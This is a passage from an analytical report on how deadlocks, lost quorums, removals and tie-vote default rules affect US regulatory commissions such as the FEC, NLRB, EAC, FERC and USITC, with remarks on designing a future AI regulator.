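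In 2010, Google asked the commission about text advertisements of up to 95 characters that would carry no disclaimer but would link to a page with one. The commission allowed them by 4–2, as Roll Call's *FEC Permits Short Google Ads Without Disclaimers* (2010) reported. But it did not explain whether either exemption applied, so its opinion gave other companies little guidance. One commenter later told the commission that people click on fewer than 1% of advertisements with links. If so, hardly anyone who saw Google's advertisements would learn who had paid for them.

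Facebook next asked about advertisements with up to 160 characters and a thumbnail picture. On 15 June 2011 the commissioners considered three draft answers, but none received four votes, according to the FEC's *AOR 2011-09 (Facebook)* (2011). The commissioners also did not reach four votes on a 2013 request about banner advertisements on mobile phones.

Facebook had failed to get an exemption, so the disclaimer requirement still formally applied. But the deadlock had the same practical effect as permission, as split votes on requests for advice often do at the FEC. *FEC Updates Online Ad Disclaimer Rules* (2023), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that the deadlocks let companies such as Facebook avoid disclaimers.

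The commission tried to settle the matter with a general rule. It asked for comments in October 2011 and received eight. It asked again in 2016, and then in 2017, when almost 150,000 people sent or signed comments, most of them favouring stronger rules or other government action. In response to a separate request that year, commissioners agreed that certain image and video advertisements on Facebook needed full disclaimers. However, they gave two different reasons and neither had four supporters, so advertisers did not learn the principle behind the decision.

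In March 2018 the commission published two alternative proposals. One would have applied the strict requirements for television and radio to online video and audio, and the other would have set looser rules for the internet. The commissioners deadlocked before that year's midterm elections. By November 2022 they had a broad draft ready, but they cancelled the vote after Cooksey and libertarian groups opposed it, and released a narrower version. The commissioners passed that version 5–0 three days later, on 1 December, with Weintraub abstaining.

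The new rule extended disclaimer requirements from websites to apps, digital devices and advertising platforms. If a full disclaimer would take up more than a quarter of the advertisement, a shorter one can name the payer and link to the full version in one click. To reach agreement, the commissioners dropped language covering payments to "promote" a message. As a result, the rule may not cover a campaign that pays an influencer to share its video. The commission left that question for another rulemaking.

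Doubts about legal authority explain less of this delay than they do in the deepfake case. A federal court had held in 2004 that Congress meant to cover at least some internet advertising. The commissioners mostly disagreed over how heavily to burden online speech. Online political advertising grew during the delay, and campaigns and other groups spent about $2.1 billion on it between 2018 and 2022.

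In *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022), the FEC rejected a suggestion that it judge each new technology separately, calling that approach "inefficient and cumbersome for both regulated parties and the Commission". Less than two years later, it chose the same approach for AI. Weaker legal authority may justify the difference, but the earlier criticism still applies. Campaigns that want to know whether a deepfake is lawful have to ask for advice or risk a complaint, and either can end in a tied vote.

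### An agreement about bitcoin

The commission could agree about new technology when the question was narrow. In November 2013 it split 3–3 on whether a political committee, the Conservative Action Fund, could accept donations in bitcoin. In May 2014 it voted 6–0 to let another committee, Make Your Laws PAC, do so. Make Your Laws had proposed to take no more than $100 from each donor per election and to collect the donor's name and other details.

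The law already let committees accept gifts other than money, so the commissioners could treat bitcoin much like donated shares. They could not agree on whether the committee could spend the bitcoin directly, so they left that question open. They soon disagreed publicly about the $100 limit too. The three commissioners in Democratic seats considered it a condition of their approval, while the Republican chairman, Lee Goodman, thought larger donations were also lawful. The committee still got a usable answer because all six commissioners, despite their disagreements about cryptocurrency, could accept small, traceable bitcoin donations.

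### Voting-machine standards without commissioners

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has a similar design, but its job is to help states run elections. Congress created it in 2002, after the disputed presidential election of 2000. It adopts voluntary standards for voting machines and accredits the laboratories that test them. The two parties share its four seats equally, and it needs three votes to act, so neither party can act alone.

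Empty seats delayed the commission's standards more than tied votes did. The commission adopted a set in December 2005 and put a revision out for comment in 2009. In December 2010 it fell from three members to two, and a year later it had none. Many House Republicans wanted to abolish the agency, and the Senate did not confirm nominees. Three new commissioners took office in January 2015 and approved the revision on 31 March. Their quick approval suggests that the lack of commissioners had delayed the revision more than any dispute over the text had.

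Meanwhile, EAC staff kept certifying machines, and laboratories that were already accredited kept testing them, but against standards that predated the first iPhone. New laboratories could not join because accreditation required a vote of the commissioners. The federal standards were voluntary, but many states had written federal testing or certification into law and so remained tied to the old version. California instead passed a law in 2013 that ended its reliance on federal certification, and it adopted its own standards the following year.

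The EAC fell to two members again in March 2018 and regained its power to act in February 2019. It had to wait until then to seek public comment on the principles for the next major revision of its standards, even though its technical advisers had endorsed the principles in 2017. It adopted the revised standards in February 2021. During both gaps, staff could keep an existing programme running but could not update it.

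### Why new technology is hard for a divided body

Commissioners who disagree about policy can still follow precedent when the conduct is familiar. New technology often leaves them without a precedent that clearly fits, so they have to choose between plausible readings of an old law, and each side tends to prefer the reading that suits its general view of regulation. If they cannot agree, the newest conduct usually goes unregulated, while older ways of doing the same thing remain subject to the rules. In 2012, a campaign that bought a television advertisement had to identify itself on screen, but one that bought a small Facebook advertisement had good reason to think nobody would make it do so.

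Waiting is sometimes sensible. The FEC's 2006 rule referred to "websites", and the spread of phone apps soon made that wording obsolete. An early rule on deepfakes might have become outdated too. But a commission that is waiting for better evidence can set a date to reconsider, while one that lacks a fourth vote can't predict when it will act.

Another regulator may be able to act first if its own laws fit better. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, ruled that AI-generated voices in automated calls count as "artificial" under a 1991 law. The law already used that word, so this reading was easier to reach than the one Public Citizen wanted from the FEC. When the FCC then planned to make broadcasters disclose AI content in political advertisements, the FEC's leaders were again divided. Cooksey objected that the plan would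 intrude on the FEC's authority, while Weintraub welcomed the FCC's expertise.

Congress could remove the doubt about authority by explicitly giving the FEC the task. But the CRS warned that without further guidance in the law, commissioners might still fail to find four votes on how to carry it out. The REAL Political Advertisements Act, a 2023 Senate bill, would have left the commission to define AI-generated content, set criteria for identifying it and design the disclaimers, and commissioners could have split on each of these decisions. If Congress wrote the definitions itself, commissioners would have less to disagree about, but only Congress could then update the wording when the technology changed.

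## Losing a quorum, and rules that keep a depleted body working

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which supervises union elections at private US companies and rules on complaints against employers and unions, has lacked a quorum three times since 2008. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. The Supreme Court ruled against two attempts to keep it working.

### Two members and almost 600 cases

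At the end of 2007 the NLRB was about to drop to two members. Its statute allowed it to delegate its powers to any group of three or more members, two of whom could decide a case. The board delegated all of them to a group of three, although one of the three had only days left to serve. After that member left, Wilma Liebman, a Democrat, and Peter Schaumber, a Republican, continued to act as the group's quorum and decided almost 600 cases before new members arrived in 2010.

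Five federal appeals courts and the Justice Department's legal advisers accepted the arrangement, according to Bednar and Phillips, but the Supreme Court rejected it 5–4 in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010). Justice Stevens held that the group had to keep three members for as long as it used the board's powers. Otherwise the board could satisfy the law by including a third member for the last minute of that member's term. Congress had raised the board's quorum from two to three when it added seats. If Congress had wanted two members to run the board indefinitely, Stevens wrote, "it could have said so in straightforward language".

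Justice Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, thought the statute's text allowed the arrangement and that Congress would have preferred a working board to a closed one. The majority read the quorum rule better, but the result did little for the balance of views that such rules are meant to protect. Liebman and Schaumber came from opposite parties and had to agree on every decision, whereas a three-member panel can decide a case 2–1. After the ruling, the board had to return to the cases still under challenge, so some workers and employers waited for a second decision on disputes they thought were settled.

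### Temporary appointments

The Constitution lets a president fill vacancies without the Senate's consent while the Senate is in recess, but these appointments expire at the end of the Senate's next session. In January 2012, when the NLRB was again down to two members, Barack Obama used this power to appoint three more. The Senate was meeting briefly every three days, usually without doing any business, and Obama's lawyers treated the whole period as a recess.

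In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held the appointments invalid because they were made during a three-day break, which is too short to count as a recess. A break of less than ten days is normally too short as well. The NLRB had therefore lacked a quorum from January 2012 until new members took office in the summer of 2013, and hundreds of its decisions lost their legal basis. The Senate can now block recess appointments by holding a short session every few days, and Bednar and Phillips note that it has not allowed one since 2012.

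A president has few other quick ways to fill a seat. When the head of a government department leaves, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act provides for an acting official, who can sign orders the next day. The Act does not cover most members of independent commissions, so a commission that loses its quorum has to wait for a nomination and a Senate vote.

### The firing of Gwynne Wilcox

In January 2025 Donald Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the NLRB, and left the board with two members. The statute allowed removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing. A judge reinstated Wilcox, but an appeals court suspended that order a few weeks later and eventually reversed it. Bednar and Phillips date the loss of the quorum to 28 March, when the appeals court suspended the order, but the board had already been unable to decide cases for most of the time since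 Wilcox was fired. By the end of the year David Prouty, a Democrat, was its only member.

The NLRB regained its quorum on 7 January 2026, when two Republicans took office, according to its *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). The Senate had confirmed them almost three weeks earlier. Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026) reported that they inherited a backlog of hundreds of cases.

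Much of the agency had kept working. Its regional offices investigated complaints, ran union elections and argued cases before the agency's own judges, and staff in Washington continued drafting decisions for future members, according to Mondaq's *NLRB Regains Its Quorum*. But nobody could issue a final ruling when a party appealed one of those judges' decisions. An employer who had lost could appeal and postpone the remedy until the board had a quorum again, so the delay hurt the two sides unequally. Some states responded with laws that let their own agencies take cases the NLRB could not decide.

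The new quorum was fragile. The board had exactly three members, and Prouty's term was due to end on 27 August 2026, as Proskauer's *New Year, New Board* pointed out. On 7 August the Republican-controlled Senate kept the board open by confirming Prouty, its only Democrat, for a second term. The Senate also confirmed James Macy, a Republican. Wiessner (2026) reported in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* that both were in a group of more than 70 nominees approved by 51–47.

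Macy's arrival also gave the NLRB the third vote that, by custom, it needs to overrule its own precedents. Two members can decide an ordinary case if three take part. Murphy and Mayer had told the Senate that they would respect the custom, so from January to August they could outvote Prouty on everyday disputes but not overturn settled rules. During those months the custom kept two members of a five-seat board from rewriting its case law, as a threshold written into law would have done, but it lasts only as long as members choose to follow it.

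### Nineteen months at the election commission

The FEC lost its quorum three months after the NLRB. Sean Cooksey resigned in January 2025 to work for Vice President Vance, and at the end of that month Trump dismissed the chair, Ellen Weintraub, who disputed that a president could do so. Allen Dickerson resigned on 30 April. That left three commissioners, one short of the four votes the commission needs. Trey Trainor left in October, and the two who remained, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, were both Democrats. The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, for about six months in 2008, nine months across 2019 and 2020, and then another six months in 2020, according to Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*.

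Before it first lost its quorum, the commission adopted Directive 10, a set of procedures for periods with fewer than four commissioners. The FEC's *Semiannual Report to Congress* explains that staff can still publish campaign finance reports, answer questions, defend lawsuits and continue investigations that commissioners have already approved. The FEC's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* adds that the agency's lawyers were still accepting complaints and recommending what to do about them, though the commission could not decide those cases. The directive also treats a motion as rejected if all the votes for it come from one party. After October 2025 that rule, read literally, left Broussard and Lindenbaum unable to approve even the minor business otherwise allowed without a quorum.

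The FEC's enforcement backlog grew quickly without a quorum. An early count in NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* found 195 pending matters, including investigations begun in 2022 and 2023. By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026). The FEC had imposed no fines in fiscal 2026 when NOTUS checked, compared with about $3.6 million in fiscal 2022. But fines had fallen every year in between, so the missing quorum accounts for only part of the drop.

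An interviewee in NPR's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members* called it a "common misconception" that the gap let lawbreakers escape, because a later commission could still bring a case within a time limit the interviewee put at seven years. This is reasonable for someone who broke the law in 2026, but not for the hundred or so older matters, because the limit for civil penalties is five years and an investigation can take two.

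A commission that regains its quorum also has to choose which cases to save. Broussard joined the FEC in December 2020, after the earlier quorum gaps, and found more than 450 cases waiting. In Campaigns & Elections' *New FEC Chair*, Broussard recalled spending many late nights reading every file to decide what should come first before time ran out. The next commissioners will have fewer experienced staff. The FEC estimated that it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in fiscal 2026.

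Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that a Senate committee did not approve them until 1 December, on a party-line vote. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December on a list of more than 100 nominees that included both, and Greenwood expected it to approve them. Time was short because Democrats had won control of the next Senate and would be able to block any nominee. Issue One, a campaign group, welcomed the confirmations before the vote took place, in a statement titled *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*.

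With Stow and Woodson, the FEC would have four commissioners, two from each party. That is just enough for a quorum, so it could lawfully decide cases, but only unanimously. Any one commissioner could block a decision, which would make deadlock more likely than with six. Broussard told NOTUS that there would be "additional work from the commissioners to get to four votes".

### Why boards run out of members

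These two agencies were not unusual. Bednar and Phillips list fifteen federal commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between Trump's return to office in January 2025 and 7 October that year. The immediate cause was a removal in eight cases, a resignation in three and an expired term in three. The fifteenth, a body meant to license insurance agents across state lines, had never had any members.

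Boards usually lose their quorum after several departures, so blaming the last one can be misleading. Bednar and Phillips attribute the FEC's loss to Dickerson's resignation, which took it below four members. But if Trump had not dismissed Weintraub, the commission would still have had four members after Dickerson left. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, has three seats and needs two members for a quorum. It lost one member to retirement and another to removal, and either departure alone would have left it able to work.

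When vacancies are filled slowly, a commission can lose its quorum and shut down. Presidents take longer to nominate commissioners than to nominate the heads of single-leader agencies. Senators from the other party often withhold support until the president also nominates somebody they want, so nominees tend to go through the Senate in groups. Sometimes the president prefers to leave a board empty. In his first term, Trump wanted to abolish the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board and declined to nominate members.

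The number of members a board can lose and still act depends on its quorum rule. Of the 76 commissions in Bednar and Phillips's study, 35 (46%) have no quorum rule in their statutes, though many of those wrote their own.

| How the rule sets the quorum | Written by Congress | Written by the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, or share of all seats | 28 | 6 |
| Majority of serving members | 4 | 9 |
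| "Majority", without saying of what | 8 | 6 |
| Another formula | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 23 |

Bednar and Phillips found no quorum rule for the remaining twelve. Congress counted vacant seats in about two-thirds of the rules it wrote, and commissions did so in about a quarter of theirs. Congress wanted several people to deliberate, while commissioners wanted to be able to finish their work. The Federal Reserve's board relaxed its own quorum rule in 2017 after operating several times with fewer than five of its seven members.

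### Removal at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years, Congress could protect members of many commissions from being fired over a policy disagreement. The Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and Bednar and Phillips found similar clauses in the statutes of 27 of the 76 commissions they studied. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the Court held the FTC's protection invalid and upheld Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner. Wiessner notes that the law that protected NLRB members is nearly identical. Wilcox's own petition to the Supreme Court was still pending in August.

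The main exception is the Federal Reserve, which sets US interest rates. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements in mortgage applications, but in *Trump v. Cook* the Court left in place the governors' protection against removal without cause. The Court had already set the Federal Reserve apart in May 2025, in an early order in Wilcox's case, by calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots in the first national banks. Congress could not easily give a new AI commission the same protection, because a new regulator would have neither that structure nor that history.

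A president can therefore empty most boards, or remove only selected members. Trump mostly removed Democrats and left Republicans in place, and Joe Biden had earlier removed Republican appointees from an advisory body on government procedure. Writing before *Slaughter*, Bednar and Phillips argued that if a removal would destroy a quorum, courts should make the president wait until the Senate has confirmed a replacement. They reasoned that the Constitution requires a president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and a commission without a quorum cannot execute them.

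*Slaughter* was a poor test of that argument. The FTC bases its quorum on the number of serving members, so removing one did not disable it. Wilcox's dismissal is a much better test because it did disable the NLRB. But a Court that grounds the removal power in the Constitution may be reluctant to make that power depend on how many seats are empty. Anyone designing a commission now should probably assume that members can lose their seats at any time.

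### Holdover and staggered terms

A *holdover* rule lets members stay after their terms end, for a limited time or until a successor arrives. Of the 76 commissions, 58 have one, and 33 of those set no time limit. The NLRB has none, so the approaching end of Prouty's term threatened to close it. With a holdover rule, the board would have kept its quorum in August 2026 whether or not the Senate acted.

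A holdover rule cannot keep a member who wants to leave. FEC commissioners can serve indefinitely after their terms end, but Dickerson resigned on the day his term ended. If he had stayed, the commission would have kept its quorum until Trainor left in October. Raymond Limon of the Merit Systems Protection Board could have served another year, but he also retired on the last day of his term. If he had stayed, the board would have had two members, enough for a quorum.

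Letting members stay indefinitely after their terms end also weakens the pressure to appoint successors. Steven Walther's FEC term ended in April 2009, but Walther did not announce his departure until January 2022. Broussard became a holdover in April 2023. A holdover member can lose the seat whenever the president and the Senate agree on a successor, which may discourage the member from making decisions that either would dislike.

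The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at US nuclear weapons sites, has a narrower rule. Its members must normally leave when their terms end, but a member whose departure would break the quorum may stay as long as the board needs them. Bednar and Phillips want Congress to make this the general rule, which would keep ordinary turnover going and reserve the exception for emergencies. Even so, the safety board lost its quorum in January 2025 when a member resigned.

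*Staggered* terms spread expiry dates so that members do not all leave at once. The Export-Import Bank, which finances US exports, lost its quorum on 20 January 2025, when the terms of three of its four serving directors ended. It regained a quorum within six weeks through acting appointments, which most commissions cannot use. For longer gaps, its statute provides for a temporary board made up mostly of officials who already hold other government posts. Such seats seldom stay empty, because an acting secretary can fill one, but their occupants answer directly to the president.

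Staggering terms only delays the loss of a quorum. Suppose a five-seat board needs three members for a quorum, loses one member each year and has no holdover rule letting members stay past their terms. If nobody appoints replacements, it keeps its quorum after the second departure and loses it at the third. The FEC's terms expire two at a time every other year. Without holdover, a full commission would drop to four members after one round and two after the next, so the Senate could deprive it of a quorum by the second round if it confirmed nobody. In both cases, an unexpected resignation or firing would shorten the delay.

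### Counting only the members who remain

The most direct remedy is to lower the quorum as the board loses members. The main versions work as follows for a five-seat board.

| Members in office | Majority of all seats | Majority of serving members | Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Consumer Product Safety Commission rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
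| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | no quorum | 2 | 2 | 2, for six months |
| 1 | no quorum | 1 | 1 | no quorum |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, used a general power to make necessary regulations to set its quorum at three members, or everyone in office if there are fewer than three. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld this rule in *Falcon Trading Group v. SEC* (1996). Other courts have gone further. One accepted a decision by four members of the eleven-seat Interstate Commerce Commission, a transport regulator, because only six members were then in office and four was a majority of them.

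A rule of this kind would have let the NLRB's two remaining members decide cases in early 2025, provided they agreed. The case at the bottom of the table shows its weakness. In April 2025 Trump removed all but one member of the board of the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises member-owned banks. The agency announced that a single member is a quorum when there are no others. On that view, the president can take a board that Congress created so that several people would argue before deciding, fire all but one member, and leave the agency under the control of the person he kept.

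Bednar and Phillips think courts should stop this. Where a statute is silent, they would require a majority of all seats and let a commission write a different rule only if Congress had clearly authorised it. They admit that this approach contradicts several appeals court rulings and would close more boards, and they acknowledge that the Supreme Court has told judges not to impose procedures on agencies beyond those Congress required. They would prefer Congress to write the majority-of-all-seats rule into the general law on administrative procedure, as a default that any specific statute could override.

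### Six months for two members

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which orders recalls of dangerous goods, has an unusual compromise in its statute's quorum rules. A quorum is normally three of its five members. If only three are in office, two are enough. If only two are in office, they are a quorum for six months after the vacancy that reduced the commission to two. The commission relied on this rule in 2006 but lost its quorum in January 2007, when the six months ran out. In 2008 Congress added a temporary two-member quorum.

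The six-month rule applied again in May 2025, when Trump removed three of the five commissioners. The remaining two could keep working immediately, without a legal manoeuvre like the one the NLRB had tried, because Congress had explicitly allowed two members to act. The rule also gives the president and the Senate a clear deadline for filling the vacancies.

But six months is short compared with how long agencies tend to go without a quorum. Two of the FEC's four gaps lasted about six months, one lasted about nine, and one lasted more than nineteen. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum for more than five years from January 2017, and 3,800 cases piled up. If the NLRB had had the CPSC's rule in January 2025, its two members could have decided cases until late July, but the board would then have been unable to decide any for more than five months. At the nuclear weapons safety board,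 the chair and one other member can use the board's powers for a year.

A longer grace period would cover more gaps, but it would also let two people govern for longer. The CPSC's rule doesn't ensure that the two come from different parties. Both must take part, so a disagreement between them stops a decision, but this check is weak if the president has kept two allies.

### Handing powers to staff before the quorum goes

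A board that expects to lose its quorum can delegate some of its work in advance. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, did so in February 2017. It had three members, exactly its quorum, and one was about to resign. On its last day with a quorum, the commission voted to give senior staff extra powers. Staff could accept new electricity and gas rates, or let them take effect on the condition that companies would refund customers if the commission later found the rates too high. They could also extend certain deadlines and approve settlements that nobody opposed.

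FERC deliberately kept the delegation modest, giving staff only the decisions that a later commission could easily reverse. Without it, many new rates would have taken effect automatically, with no order to protect customers' refunds. Staff could not settle the hardest disputes or approve major new gas pipelines, so those waited until the quorum returned in August. The extra powers were due to expire two weeks later.

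Other agencies have standing rules for when they lack a quorum. The FTC's rules pass many of its functions to any remaining commissioner, or to its general counsel if no commissioners remain. The Merit Systems Protection Board lets a lone member do little more than help the parties settle. Some statutes forbid delegating the most important powers. FEC commissioners, for example, cannot delegate their votes on new rules.

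The law is unsettled on whether a delegation survives after the body that made it loses its quorum. *New Process Steel* dealt only with a delegation to board members. In a footnote, the Court said it was not casting doubt on earlier delegations to the NLRB's regional directors or general counsel, but that these raised "a separate question that our decision does not address". Bednar and Phillips at one point say the Court acknowledged that such delegations remain valid, which overstates the footnote.

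The argument that a delegation lapses when a commission loses its quorum comes from the law of agency. An agent normally loses authority when the person they act for can no longer act. The D.C. Circuit used this reasoning in *Laurel Baye Healthcare v. NLRB* (2009), when it ruled against the two-member NLRB before the Supreme Court did. The argument for survival is that a commission continues to exist when its members leave, and its lawful orders remain in force. Nobody thinks a commission's regulations lapse when it loses its quorum, and a delegation looks much like a regulation.

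Most courts have taken the second view where staff are concerned. Four federal appeals courts, including the D.C. Circuit itself in 2015, have let NLRB staff keep using powers they received before the board lost its quorum. The practical case for this is strongest for regional directors, who run union elections under rules that let the losing side ask the board for review later. But the D.C. Circuit relied partly on deference to the NLRB's own reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court abolished that kind of deference in 2024. The 2015 ruling still stands, but another court would have to interpret the statute independently.

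Congress can remove most of the doubt by specifying in the statute which powers staff keep and for how long. It would also have to decide whom they answer to. Civil servants may know the subject better than the commissioners, but nobody elected or confirmed them, and a commission with no members cannot correct their mistakes. Agencies sometimes record delegations only in internal manuals, so outsiders may not know which powers staff hold.

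### When an easy quorum lets one party rule alone

Any rule that helps a depleted board act also helps whoever remains on it, which matters more now that presidents can choose who remains. If the quorum is counted from serving members, a president can fire the opposition's appointees and keep a working board of allies. If the quorum is a majority of all seats, the same firings may leave the board unable to act until the president fills some seats. Bednar and Phillips think counting all seats would discourage such firings.

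The events of 2025 give limited support to that hope. Trump removed members of the NLRB, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination at work, even though the removals left all three without a quorum. The threat of a shutdown deters only a president who needs the board to act. Trump was dismissing thousands of federal employees when the board that hears their appeals stopped working, so the shutdown did him little harm. He also removed the leaders of the African Development Foundation and the US Institute of Peace as part of a plan to eliminate both organizations.

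The choice of quorum therefore depends on which abuse seems more likely. A strict quorum protects against a president who wants to use the board's powers without opposition, but it also gives a president who dislikes the board an easy way to close it. As with a tied vote, closing an AI regulator would block new models if developers need its approval, and would leave dangerous models on the market if the regulator must order their removal.

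Of the 76 commissions, 46 limit party membership, usually by capping the number of seats any one party can hold. Such a cap does not require the board to have any members from outside the president's party. On a five-seat board where no party may hold more than three seats, three members of the president's party and two vacancies satisfy both the cap and a three-member quorum.

Bednar and Phillips suggest that a commission should have a quorum only if its current members include people from at least two parties. They would count members in office, not those attending, so that a minority member could not stop business by staying away. The NLRB of August 2026 would meet this requirement because Prouty was still a member, while a board of three Republicans would not. The clause protects against one-party rule, but it would also give a president who could fire the only minority member another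 way to shut down the board.

A less drastic compromise is to let the quorum shrink but set a minimum. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal help for poor Americans, sets its quorum at a majority of the directors in office, but never fewer than four. The quorum falls as members leave, but a single remaining director cannot act as the whole board. On a six-seat AI board, a similar rule with a minimum of three would let four serving members meet when one is ill, but would not let two members license a frontier model on their own.

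## What a tie vote does by default

A board with every seat filled and a lawful quorum can still tie. Bednar (2018), in *Statutory Characteristics and Current Configurations of Independent Commissions*, surveyed 24 US commissions and found only two with an even number of seats, the FEC and the US International Trade Commission (USITC). The USITC decides whether unfairly priced or subsidised imports are harming American producers. It has six seats and the same party limit as the FEC. A 3–3 split at the FEC blocks an investigation, but at the USITC it counts as a finding of harm, and importers pay extra duties.

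Under the common-law rule, a tied motion fails. Legislators can replace that rule, as Congress did for the trade commission, or keep it and specify what can go ahead when a motion fails.

| What the members vote on | Result of an even split |
|---|---|
| Whether the FEC investigates a campaign | No investigation |
| Whether the communications regulator frees a company from a rule | The company gets its relief when the deadline passes |
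| Whether the energy regulator accepts a utility's new rate | The new rate takes effect |
| Whether the energy regulator changes an existing rate after a complaint | The existing rate stays |
| Whether imports are harming a US industry | Duties follow |
| Whether to stop a chemical weapons inspection | Inspectors go in |
| Whether to approve a nuclear test-ban inspection | Inspectors stay out |

### A broadband petition that no commissioner granted

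US telephone companies can ask the FCC, the communications regulator, to stop applying a rule to them. The FCC has a year to respond and can take another 90 days (D.C. Circuit, 2006). If it has not denied the petition by then, the petition is *deemed granted* and succeeds automatically.

Verizon petitioned for relief from several rules on its broadband services. One of the FCC's five seats was vacant, and the other four commissioners split 2–2 on a draft order that would have granted only part of the petition. The deadline passed without an order, and the FCC announced in a press release that the petition had been granted by operation of law, so Verizon got everything it had asked for. If the two commissioners who voted no thought even partial relief was too generous, they ended up giving Verizon more than the draft would have.

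Rival carriers and New Jersey's advocate for utility customers challenged the grant in court. They argued that the tie should count as a denial, and that otherwise the grant was arbitrary because the FCC had given no reasons for it. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007). Judge Randolph wrote that the votes were acts of individual commissioners, and that Congress had granted the petition by deciding in advance what would happen if the FCC did not deny it, so there was no agency decision for a court to review.

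The challengers warned that commissioners could now shield any petition they liked from review by doing nothing. Randolph replied that this followed from the system Congress had chosen, and that nobody had shown bad faith. The lack of proof is not very reassuring, because a court that cannot review a deadlock has little chance to learn why it happened. Randolph also conceded that the ruling left courts without jurisdiction over "what may be the hardest cases", those difficult enough to split the commission.

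### A tied vote that a court could review

Electricity rates have a similar default with a shorter deadline. A utility that wants to change its rates gives FERC, the energy regulator, 60 days' notice, and the change can take effect unless FERC acts.

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for about 50 million people in the United States. It holds auctions that pay power plants for promising to be available three years later. In December 2019 FERC voted 2–1 to make PJM set minimum bids for plants that received state subsidies, to stop those plants from pushing auction prices down. PJM came to believe that this made consumers pay twice, once for the subsidised plants and again for the plants that replaced them in the auction. In July 2021 it filed a much narrower rule. FERC's four commissioners split 2–2, and the new rule took effect in September when FERC's 60 days to act ran out. PJM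 could therefore drop the strict rule with the support of two of the four commissioners, the same number of votes that had imposed it when only three voted.

The result depended on who had started the process. If someone had instead filed a complaint against PJM's existing strict rule, FERC could have changed it only after a majority found it unlawful, so a 2–2 vote would have left it in place.

A few years earlier, no court could have reviewed the tie. In a 2016 case brought by Public Citizen, the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review a FERC deadlock, as it had already held for the FCC, and left it to Congress to fix any unfairness. Congress changed the law in 2018. If FERC's commissioners now divide two against two and the deadline passes, courts must treat the failure to act as an order accepting the new rate. Each commissioner must also put a written explanation on the record. The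 same provision covers rate changes that take effect because FERC has no quorum.

The Third Circuit's *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2024) was the first ruling under the new law. Associations of power generators argued that a deadlocked commission has no reasons of its own, so any rate change that follows from a tie must be arbitrary. The judges answered that this argument would let anyone cancel such a change by suing. They relied instead on an 86-page statement by the two commissioners who favoured PJM's rule. The statement included an estimate that ignoring subsidised plants could cost consumers $3.4 billion by 2030. The judges also considered the two opponents' statements, found the supporters' reasoning rational and backed by evidence, and upheld the rule.

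*Reviewing Agency Indecision*, a commentary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, calls it "a bit weird" to let half the commission speak for all of it, but considers this the most sensible way to carry out Congress's instruction. The judges pointed out that two commissioners can also bind FERC when only three take part. But their approach favours whichever side the default favours. Courts defer to FERC on how to design rates, so two commissioners who like a utility's proposal need only defend it competently, while two who dislike it must show that the defence is irrational. The judges did not decide whether one commissioner's reasons could be enough if a rate took effect while FERC had no quorum.

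### When a tie counts as yes

The trade commission's default goes further, because a tie there places a new burden on somebody. *U.S. First Written Submission* (2016), in which the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) defended this rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO), explains how it works. Each commissioner announces a vote in public and must later give reasons. If the commissioners voting split evenly on whether imports are injuring an American industry or threatening to, the law treats the tie as a finding that they are.

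On 14 July 2015 the commission split 3–3 on car and light-truck tyres from China. The European Rubber Journal (2015) listed duties of about 21% to 101% on three manufacturers to offset Chinese subsidies. The vote followed party lines, according to an Inside US Trade report quoted in *Tie Votes at the ITC and WTO* (2015), which called it a victory for the United Steelworkers union. Ikenson (2015), a trade analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that the importers needed four votes to win while the American industry needed only three. The U.S. Court of International Trade later upheld the commission's decision.

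USTR's *U.S. Responses to the Panel's Questions Following the First Panel Meeting* (2017) called such ties "infrequent". Court records fit that description, showing at least six ties that counted as yes between 1988 and 2015, on brass sheet, industrial belts, Swedish steel pipes, magnesium, wind towers and tyres. The true number is probably higher, because a tie appears in these records only if somebody sued. Another tie is possible, since all six seats were filled when USITC (2026) announced a unanimous vote on Chinese fence parts in November.

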